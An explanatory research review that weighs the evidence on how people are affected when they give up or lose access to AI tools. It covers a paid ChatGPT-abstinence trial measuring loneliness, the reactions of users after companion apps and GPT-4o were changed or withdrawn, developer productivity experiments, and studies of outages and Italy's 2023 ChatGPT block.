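The researchers considered two opposite ways a practical tool could affect someone's social life. It could save time that people then spend with friends, or it could replace the colleagues or relatives they would otherwise have asked for help, and the conversations that come with asking. Less loneliness and more contact during the break fit the second explanation better.

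Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. However, only 7.7 percent of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to people in place of AI, which is about 20 people if everyone who finished gave an answer. A larger share, 18.8 percent, described seeking more interaction in general, and 9.2 percent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives, and about 9 percent reported worse or mixed effects.

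These answers are useful examples but weak evidence of cause. They came only from the two-week group, so nobody knows how many people in the control group would also have said they saw more of their friends in June.

The researchers also tested whether people whose social lives had improved after one week were less lonely at the end. Time spent socializing seemed to account for a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social interactions for a reduction of 0.054. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They randomized who gave up AI but not whose social lives improved, so cause and effect could be reversed. People who were already becoming less lonely might have enjoyed company more.

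Other experiments make it plausible that small exchanges matter. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 first-semester students. Those who texted a randomly chosen student every day became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI did no better than those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that talking to a chatbot seems to have made people lonelier in a trial with more than 12,000 French adults.

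The people participants asked for help still had their own AI assistants. A colleague who explained a spreadsheet formula may have just looked it up in ChatGPT. If an outage hit the whole office, she might be less able to help, or too busy with her own work. But everyone would also have the same reason to talk to each other. The trial removed AI from scattered individuals, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

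### Older accounts mattered more than heavier use

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. People whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average had an additional reduction of about 0.11. Daily time spent with AI made almost no difference to the effect (0.002).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. If so, predicting the effect of a shutdown would require knowing how long people had organized their lives around AI. But if AI displaces human contact, people who use it for three hours a day should also gain more from a break than those who use it for 20 minutes, and they did not. People may have estimated their own usage badly, which would hide a real relationship between usage and benefit.

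The trial did not randomize how long people had used AI, so the result for account age could also have another cause. People who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ in occupation, income or temperament from those who joined last spring, and these differences could affect how they respond to a break.

### Did people go back to their old level of use?

Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the control group and using it less intensively. These answers came from 442 people, 326 of whom agreed to share their ChatGPT usage records.

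The records do not confirm the difference. Members of the two-week group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before the trial, or about five minutes less a day. But this change was not significantly different from the control group's, and the changes in messages and sessions did not differ significantly either.

Participants may have believed they were using AI less than they were, or wanted to appear to have learned something from the break. The 2018 Facebook trial had a similar discrepancy, with a smaller reduction among people who copied the figure from their phone's settings. The survey and the records may also have differed because the survey asked about AI use in general, while the records covered only ChatGPT. People who shared their records may also have differed from those who refused. Comparing the survey answers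 and the records of the same 326 people would help separate these explanations.

The records do not rule out that ChatGPT is habit-forming. The researchers analyzed usage on a logarithmic scale, and if they used natural logarithms, the confidence interval for messages runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about 40 percent. In the smartphone experiment, use was about 12 percent lower than usual in the three weeks after the payments ended. A drop of that size in ChatGPT use would be well within the interval, so the trial could easily have missed it.

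Even a clear reduction in use would not have proved that a habit had weakened, because a participant who learned that her brother gives better cooking advice than ChatGPT would also use ChatGPT less.

### Who was missing, and who could cheat

The trial included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. The curve fitted to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' hypothetical survey implies that about a quarter of US users would refuse that amount. Those users could include a freelancer whose income depends on AI, or someone who talks to it every night and might well become lonelier without it.

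Participants could also get around the block. The extension would detect ChatGPT use on a participant's phone if she used the same account, but not if she used a second account or the Gemini or Claude app. The researchers asked about violations, but admitting one could cost a participant $80.

Undetected AI use would probably make the measured effect too small. If the effect of assignment is 0.10 and 81 percent of the group abstained, the effect of abstaining is about 0.12. If only 60 percent really abstained, it rises to 0.17. Both figures are rough, since someone who sent one message on day nine counts as a violator but went without AI for almost all of the two weeks.

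### What dropout could have done to the result

Only 74.3 percent of the control group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 85.9 percent of the two-week group. This is probably because control participants could earn only the small survey payments after their single day, while the others could still earn an $80 bonus. The Danish Facebook trial listed by Allcott and colleagues had the same problem.

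Zhao and colleagues corrected for dropout in two ways. Their main analysis used all the answers each person gave before leaving, and assumed that people with the same recorded answers and characteristics were equally likely to leave, however lonely they later became. As a check, they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who left, and the estimates were similar. Neither method can correct for differences the researchers did not measure, such as a breakup in the second week that led someone to leave.

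A bounding analysis asks instead how much damage dropout could have done in the worst case. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method of this kind for a job training experiment, in which wages were known only for people who had found work. For the AI trial, it would work as follows:

1. Calculate how many people in the two-week group finished only because they were in that group. The difference in completion rates is about 11.7 percentage points, which is 13.6 percent of the group's finishers (11.65/85.9), or about 36 of 263 people.
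2. Nobody can identify these 36 people, so first assume that they were the least lonely finishers. Remove them and compare the groups again. This gives the least favorable estimate for the break.
3. Then put them back, remove the 36 loneliest finishers and compare again, which gives the most favorable estimate.

If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.6 percent from one end shifts the average by 0.25 standard deviations. For an effect of −0.10, the bounds are therefore −0.35 and +0.15, before allowing for sampling error. People's baseline answers can narrow this range, because the method can then trim the part of each score that the baseline does not predict. With a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and final scores, the bounds would be −0.25 and +0.05. They would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which would be high for a questionnaire repeated three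 weeks later.

Dropout could therefore explain the whole result, but only in a far-fetched worst case. To produce a difference of 0.10 by dropout alone, the additional 36 finishers would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations less lonely, on average, than the group's other finishers. Such a large gap is unlikely if they differed only in that an $80 bonus kept them in the study. A smaller gap could still account for part of the effect. The calculation also somewhat overstates how much dropout could matter, because the estimate of 0.10 also uses the surveys during the break, and some people who left early had answered those.

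Lee's method assumes that no one who would have stayed in the study as a control dropped out because they were assigned to the two-week group. This is doubtful here because someone who found life without AI unbearable might have quit both the break and the surveys. Lee describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that avoids this assumption, but it would require trimming up to 30 percent of the two-week group's finishers and 19 percent of the control group's, and the bounds would be more than three times as wide.

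Equal completion rates in the two groups would have helped more than a better correction. In the job training experiment, wages were missing for about 54 percent of people 90 weeks after the start. The bounds on the program's effect were still close together, at 4.2 and 4.3 percent, because nearly equal shares of both groups had jobs.

### A small effect in a trial planned for a larger one

The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. They could detect this smaller effect partly because they measured each person several times.

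When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be exaggerated. If the true effect on loneliness were 0.05, a trial as precise as this one would find a significant reduction about one time in five, and those significant estimates would average about 0.11. The published estimate could therefore reflect a true effect of 0.10, or an effect half that size that the trial overestimated by chance.

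The team also departed from its preregistered plan, which was to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for baseline scores. The main analysis instead uses all the survey waves and adjusts for demographic characteristics. Both changes make sense because they use more of the data. The researchers report that results were consistent without the demographic adjustments, and that an analysis closer to the original plan, weighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. Those estimates could still differ from the main ones in whether they are statistically significant.

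The plan listed loneliness and emotional state as separate predictions, so the researchers did not correct the p-values for testing both. A simple correction would double the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had predicted the result, so it should not be dismissed, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped pay the participants through a research grant. The researchers say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

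### How the result compares with quitting Facebook

The 0.10 standard deviation reduction in loneliness is a different outcome from the 0.09 improvement in well-being among people who left Facebook in 2018, though the two effects are similar in size. People can see more of their colleagues and feel less isolated without being happier, which is roughly what the AI trial found on average.

Emotional state is a better basis for comparison, because Zhao's team used the measure from the 2018 Facebook trial. In the 2020 Facebook trial, emotional state improved by 0.06. The AI trial, which was much smaller, found no significant change. Its estimate at the follow-up was 0.076, with a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. That range includes both zero and effects larger than Facebook's, so the trial cannot show that giving up AI improves people's mood less than giving up Facebook does.

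### Prices, attachment and skills

The researchers did not ask participants how much money they would want for giving up AI assistants, before or after the break. Facebook users wanted less money to stay off the site after four weeks without it. Nobody knows whether AI users would also want less after a break, or would want more because they had discovered how much they needed the assistants.

The trial did not measure attachment either. The surveys asked about problematic use, but blocking all assistants could not show whether anyone missed ChatGPT in particular. To test that, the researchers would have had to block only ChatGPT.

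Participants worked about as many hours without AI as the control group did with it. The study did not establish whether the quality or quantity of their work changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*. A programmer who works eight hours either way may fix half as many bugs without an AI assistant. The two-week group felt more competent at the follow-up, but people can feel more capable without becoming more skilled. Participants did no test tasks without AI, so the trial did not measure lost or regained skill.

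A smaller study at the University of Calgary includes tests of this kind. According to its recruitment page, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, participants go through four phases over about two weeks: normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block and a return to normal use. They visit a laboratory five times to do thinking tasks while sensors record brain and heart activity. The second phase could also provide evidence about self-control if the researchers record how often people bypass a block they had agreed to. But everyone appears to go through the phases in the same order, so it may be hard to tell whether any improvement on the later tests comes from the break or from practice.

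## What happened when AI companions were changed or withdrawn

Since 2023, companies have repeatedly changed or shut down AI companions without asking their users. After the changes that researchers have studied most closely, users' online posts became more negative, and some users wrote about the loss as a death. These changes were not randomized, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but they affected people who would never have signed up for one.

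| Date | What the company did | Who lost something | Comparison available |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removed erotic role-play | Users worldwide | Posts before and after, and the same weeks of 2022 |
| 2023 | Soulmate shut down | All users | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | People who preferred that model | Posts before and after |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors | Users under 18 | None for minors specifically |
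| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Paying users who still chose it | Number of protest posts over time |
| July 2026 | Doubao and Qwen dropped companion features | Users in China | None |

### Replika without erotic role-play

Replika gives each user an AI character that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere and without warning. Characters that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

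*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit's Replika forums. Software classified about 25 percent of posts as negative before the update and 38 percent after it. When the researchers subtracted the change over the same weeks of 2022, a rise of 12 percentage points remained. Another Replika update, in June 2023, did not have this effect.

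These percentages do not show how much any one person's mood changed, because the number of posts quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day. If the regulars had gone on posting exactly as before and 42 percent of the additional posts were negative, the overall share would still have reached 38 percent. Some of the additional posts may have come from people who rarely wrote anything until they had a complaint.

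Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. The researchers also read 100 of the posts the software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five clearly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika.

De Freitas and his coauthors later extended the work to ChatGPT, using 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika, and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The 13 percent figure for Replika is about half the starting figure in the 2024 paper, although the two cover nearly the same weeks, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

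The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that the app had ceased to exist, and then to imagine losing a favorite app, a favorite brand, a pet and other things. Users expected to be about equally disappointed by losing Replika and losing a favorite app (both 75 on a 100-point scale). But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product, with a score of 64, compared with 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. This is some of the best evidence that attachment differs from ordinary liking for a product, although the participants came from Replika's own online communities and were predicting how they would feel.

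### The end of Soulmate

Some unhappy Replika users moved to a competing app called Soulmate, and a few stayed even after Replika restored the feature, according to Futurism. Soulmate shut down later in 2023, with about a week's notice.

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, one man told her, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." Others were only disappointed, Syracuse University iSchool reports. The study had no comparison group, so it shows what the loss meant to some users but not how common each reaction was.

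Most of the 58 coped by saving their character's persona to recreate it on another platform. They were trying to move the old companion rather than find a new one of similar quality, which is what an economist would usually mean by a substitute. One user described by Futurism asked his chatbot a series of questions before the closure and used them to build an imitation elsewhere. Another asked her chatbot whether she should copy it, and it told her not to. She held a mourning ritual the day before the app closed.

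### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and some users treated it as a friend. After protests, OpenAI soon made it available again to paying users. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model, and did so on February 13.

These events come closer than the Soulmate closure to separating the loss of a particular AI from the loss of AI in general. People who lost GPT-4o still had GPT-5 in the same app, so anyone who only wanted an assistant could keep working.

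Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the #keep4o protest movement. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 6 percent expressed both attachment and practical reliance. One user complained that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business".

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts published under one hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent alternative. A language model sorted the posts, and a post could count toward two reasons. The collected posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so a small group of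 committed protesters could have strongly influenced these percentages.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users could not. If 5 percent of users had paid accounts, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1 percent could also be hundreds of thousands of people.

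A small group can also write a large share of the complaints. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis that found emotional engagement in at least 30.5 percent of complaints about GPT-5, and contrasts this with OpenAI's estimate of 1.9 percent. OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT messages, not of complaints, so both could be right.

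### Character.AI's limits on minors

On Character.AI, people talk to AI characters that they or other users have created. Several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, and on October 29, 2025, it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited minors to two hours a day. The full ban took effect on November 25, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

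In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children who lost an AI companion too quickly might harm themselves. No study described here measured whether this happened. Reddit posts rarely reveal a writer's age, and minors who lost access may have had little reason to keep posting.

The ban could still be a good natural experiment. Users just under 18 lost open-ended chat and those just over 18 kept it, but the two groups should otherwise be very similar. To compare them, researchers would need the company's records and reliable ages. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about how the company would verify ages. If many 17-year-olds passed as adults, the measured effect would be too small.

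A year later, adults also risked losing their characters. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer would keep the platform running. The sale covers 21 million user accounts and still has to go before a court, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

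### How long the distress lasted

On the Replika forums, the daily share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly all of the 26 days that De Freitas and colleagues observed. Their data ended before the company restored the old version, so they could not see whether restoring it calmed people down.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, they analyzed Reddit posts from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant as a comparison, to help account for other events that might have affected people's mood.

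Software searched 7.1 million posts and comments for signs of distress. After a typical change, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 percent, stress by 6 percent and suicidal thoughts by 11.5 percent. If 20 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would have afterwards. The 95 percent interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a fall of about 1 percent to a rise of about 25 percent. The software relied on words and short phrases, so it may have misread some posts about the "death" of a chatbot.

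Reactions were stronger when a change took away something users relied on to maintain the relationship, such as access to a particular model, and when the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Without such help, the odds of a post expressing loneliness initially rose by 49 percent more than with it, but this difference then shrank by about 4 percent a day. At that rate, it would be down to 14 percent after a week and gone after ten or eleven days.

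The fading may mean that users recovered, that the unhappiest users left the forum, or that everyone else got tired of the subject. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people over time, which neither study did.

The collection of events probably also makes companion changes look more upsetting than they usually are. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was documented evidence of a negative reaction, so they would have left out a model update that nobody minded.

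The GPT-4o protests lasted more than two weeks. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, six months after the first removal, and then declined gradually. This shows only that the campaign lasted, since people can protest for months without being distressed the whole time.

It is also unclear how many people found substitutes. Only 2.3 percent of the #keep4o posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch, but people who had happily switched had little reason to use the hashtag. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that some users wrote behavioral instructions to preserve their companion's personality when the underlying model changed. These users might look like satisfied GPT-5 users in OpenAI's records while still trying to get GPT-4o back.

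### Losses that a paid trial would miss

Unlike the participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial, Replika users had not agreed to the change and did not know how long it would last.

Whether users choose the loss and know it is coming probably affects how bad it feels. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of research on how companion relationships end, reports that people generally felt more closure when they had ended the relationship themselves than when a company abruptly changed it. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which users felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Two equally attached people could therefore react very differently if one took a paid break and the other faced a sudden shutdown.

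Recent events in China suggest that losing a particular character matters a great deal to some users. A trial that blocks all chatbots cannot isolate the effect of that loss. On July 15, 2026, new rules against AI services that induce emotional dependence took effect, and the chatbots Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features the same day. Sixth Tone reports that Qwen's shut down immediately, while Doubao users had three months to move their characters to a sister app.

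Some users saved years of conversations, hoping to rebuild their characters. Others refused because they felt a copy with the same memories would not be the same companion. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes a restaurant owner who refused. She still opens the old chat at night and falls asleep reading it, and a better chatbot would not make up for what she lost.

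She might also have refused any amount a researcher could afford to pay, and so never have entered a trial. But users in these studies were not asked to name a price, so the results cannot show whether one user in 20 or one in 20,000 would refuse any offer.

### A worse product or a broken promise?

People can be angry about a change to an AI without being attached to it. Replika removed a feature that some customers had paid for with a $299.99 lifetime subscription. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 before the change to 321 after it, five times the number that mentioned mental health problems. Customers who wanted their money back may simply have felt cheated.

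The GPT-4o protests also included many ordinary complaints. Some users thought GPT-5 was less creative, and one quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said it "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself". Almost three quarters of the posts in Lai's sample did not express attachment. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, Lai concluded that the main cause of the collective protest was the forced switch, not attachment alone.

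Both explanations fit some of the evidence, but they have different implications for measuring dependence. If GPT-5 was worse for someone's work, that person lost value, which is one part of dependence. Anger at a broken promise is not dependence, because someone can resent a company's behavior and still manage well without its product.

Two experiments by De Freitas and colleagues help separate these explanations, although both used imaginary updates. In the first, 320 users of companion apps read about an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. When the company offered to restore the original, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39. If people had only cared about getting their companion back, the offer should have helped more, though some may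 have doubted that the restored character would be the same, or no longer trusted the company.

The second experiment tested whether people would mourn after their companion improved. Some participants imagined that it had become better at understanding language. Others imagined that it could talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Expected mourning was 21 in the first group and 40 in the second, compared with 14 when nothing changed. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable, so a worse product cannot easily explain the difference. This suggests that people also care about what a change means for the relationship.

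Surprise alone also doesn't easily explain the timing of the GPT-4o protests. The sudden removal in August drew fewer posts than the final retirement, even though OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the retirement. But by then the protesters were organized and had more reason to believe the loss was permanent.

Users' accounts of their motives do not settle the question. Some of the Chinese users insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their "digital intellectual property". They may have meant it, but they were protesting under rules aimed at emotional dependence, so admitting to it would have weakened their case.

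## Refusals, outages and skill tests among people who work with AI

METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, announced in February that its experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers no longer gave reliable results. The main reason was that more developers refused to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Their refusals are also evidence of how much some developers would lose without it.

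### Developers who held back tasks

The experiment started in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier METR study. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers then recorded how long each task took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | When the study began | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
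|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The slowdown in the first row reflects the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI today. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, estimates that successive generations of coding tools have together raised the number of code changes by 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

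The later rows of the table probably understate the speed-up because the study is missing some developers and tasks. Some developers stayed out because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

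Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on five of them and eight hours on the other five, so it saves 45 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will measure a saving of 10 percent.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

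In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data to see how much selection could matter. AI saved an estimated 12 percent of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. When TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving rose from 6 to about 20 percent. TFD deliberately made choices that favored large speed-ups, so the 20 percent figure illustrates how selection could work but does not correct for it.

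### What a refusal reveals about price

METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first study and $50 in the second. It thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

Take a task that a developer will do in any case, in a hours with AI or b hours without it. Her time is worth v dollars an hour to her, and METR pays w dollars an hour. If she submits the task, she has an even chance of having to do it without AI. On average she earns w(a + b)/2 and loses v(b − a)/2 in additional time, so submitting it is worthwhile only if

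w(a + b) > v(b − a)

If a developer's time is worth $100 an hour and METR pays her $50, she will submit a task only if AI makes her less than three times as fast. If METR pays $150, she will submit every task. The pay cut alone could therefore remove from the study the tasks on which AI helps her most.

A refusal also sets a lower bound on her willingness to accept (WTA). Doing the 20-hour task by hand would take her 18 more hours, worth $1,800 to her, and METR would pay her $1,000 for the whole task. If she refuses, her WTA for doing this task without AI is probably more than $1,000. She may also refuse because she dislikes recording her time or finds the manual work tedious. One participant compared the manual work to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

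The typical chatbot user in the US survey would have gone a month without AI for about $11, so these developers are clearly unusual. But METR did not offer different people different rates, so we can't tell from the refusals how many would have agreed for $100 or $300 an hour.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though those tasks may be less like their real work. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer keep a favorite task out of the experiment, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise for the same number of developers. METR also plans to use observational data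 and questionnaires, which do not require anyone to give up AI.

### Three reasons people slow down without AI

Even a perfect version of METR's experiment would not separate the effect of lost skill from the help AI gives. The hypothetical programmer described earlier fixes eight bugs a day with his assistant and four without it, but he fixed five before he had it. An experiment today would find that AI halves his time per bug, but it saves only 37.5 percent of the time he took before he had the assistant. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes one of the researchers behind METR's 2025 study as saying that experience with AI may make people worse at programming without it, which would increase the measured speed-up even if the AI had not improved.

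He may also have rebuilt his workflow around the assistant. Suppose he has stopped keeping notes on how the code fits together because the assistant can explain it. On his first day without AI he fixes only two bugs, since he has to work out where everything is. After two weeks he is back to four because he has written new notes, not because he has relearned how to fix bugs.

The three losses call for different remedies. If the AI is just faster than its users, they will be slower until it returns. People can fix a disrupted workflow by reorganizing and a faded skill by practising, but either may take longer than the outage. Both kinds of recovery look the same in a record of bugs fixed per day.

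### When the AI goes down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used software failures to look for lasting changes in skill. The study covered 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore, and raised the number of problems they solved per hour by an average of 15 percent.

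The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In one case, an engineer had crashed it with a load test, which had nothing to do with how busy the support workers were. If the workers had only been relying on the suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed during these failures, or fallen below it if their skills had faded.

During outages, workers finished chats faster than they had before the assistant was introduced. The improvement was small if the outage came one month after they started using the assistant, but larger after three months. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved the most, and those who often ignored them did not improve. This suggests that workers learned from the suggestions, although they chose how closely to follow them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

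The size of the improvement is doubtful. Compared with before adoption, chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter during failures and 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working. It would be strange if workers were faster without the assistant. Failures were rare, and the chats that came in during them may have been easier. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so they could not check whether shorter chats were as good.

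The result may not carry over to AI that does the whole job. The support workers saw examples of good replies and had to decide whether to send them, whereas a programmer who accepts a finished program without reading it has much less to learn from.

More recently, a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more short-term institutional investors. Prices also moved less, which is consistent with fewer people trading on new information.

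These investors probably used ChatGPT routinely to digest news. They may still have been able to read an earnings report unaided, but decided to wait an hour for the chatbot to come back. The paper's finding is therefore better evidence that they had changed how they work than that their skills had weakened. Some outages also disrupt other services. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare affected ChatGPT and many other services around the world, and a fall in trading on such a day could have many causes.

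*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes a mixture of emotional attachment, practical reliance and adaptation. It helps show how people react to an outage, but people who calmly carried on working had little reason to post.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain before and after the block. The study used public records of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

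Losing ChatGPT did not reduce overall output. Less experienced users in Italy became about 10 percent more likely to record any productive activity on a given day in the first two working days, and the quality of their work also improved. Experienced users' overall output showed no clear change, but over a longer period they became less likely to close issues (reports of bugs or other work to be done). They may have been using ChatGPT mainly to find bugs.

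The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been hindering beginners. They cite a study in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Today's models are far better at programming, so a block now would probably have a different effect.

The block also came only four months after ChatGPT's release. Few programmers could have rebuilt their work around it by then, let alone lost skills through years of use. The study mostly measures how useful an early, error-prone tool was, so it is weak evidence about dependence today.

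The study is also limited because the GitHub records do not show who had been using ChatGPT. The researchers found tentative signs that Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. The effect on beginners shrank after the first two days, possibly because they had found a way back to ChatGPT. The first week of the block was also the week before Easter, when programmers in the four countries may have taken different days off. The researchers checked for seasonal effects by looking at GitHub actions for which people don't use ChatGPT, and concluded that such effects were unlikely to explain the results.

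### Four days of work without a chatbot

Records of output cannot show what people do when they lose an AI tool. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without chatbots for four days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The researchers chose people who relied heavily on AI for practical tasks and paid them about $48.

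Participants postponed some tasks until after the study and abandoned others. They underestimated how long work would take without AI, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Several lowered their standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect. Counting only hours or only finished tasks would miss some of these adjustments.

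Asking other people for help was uncomfortable. One participant feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. Still, some found human help better than the chatbot's, which fits the increase in social contact in the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues. Participants also felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

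Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganized their work around AI, not that they had lost skill. The postponed tasks and bad time estimates support this interpretation. But all ten participants also said that AI had held back their skills, and the developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The study did not test what participants could do unaided, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

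One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Like METR's developers, she would have been missing from the study when AI mattered most to her. She had also never learned to do the task alone, so her case differs from one in which a skill has faded.

Participants also felt pressure to use AI. One said his professor had told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. He might have found the four days easier if everyone in his lab had gone without AI.

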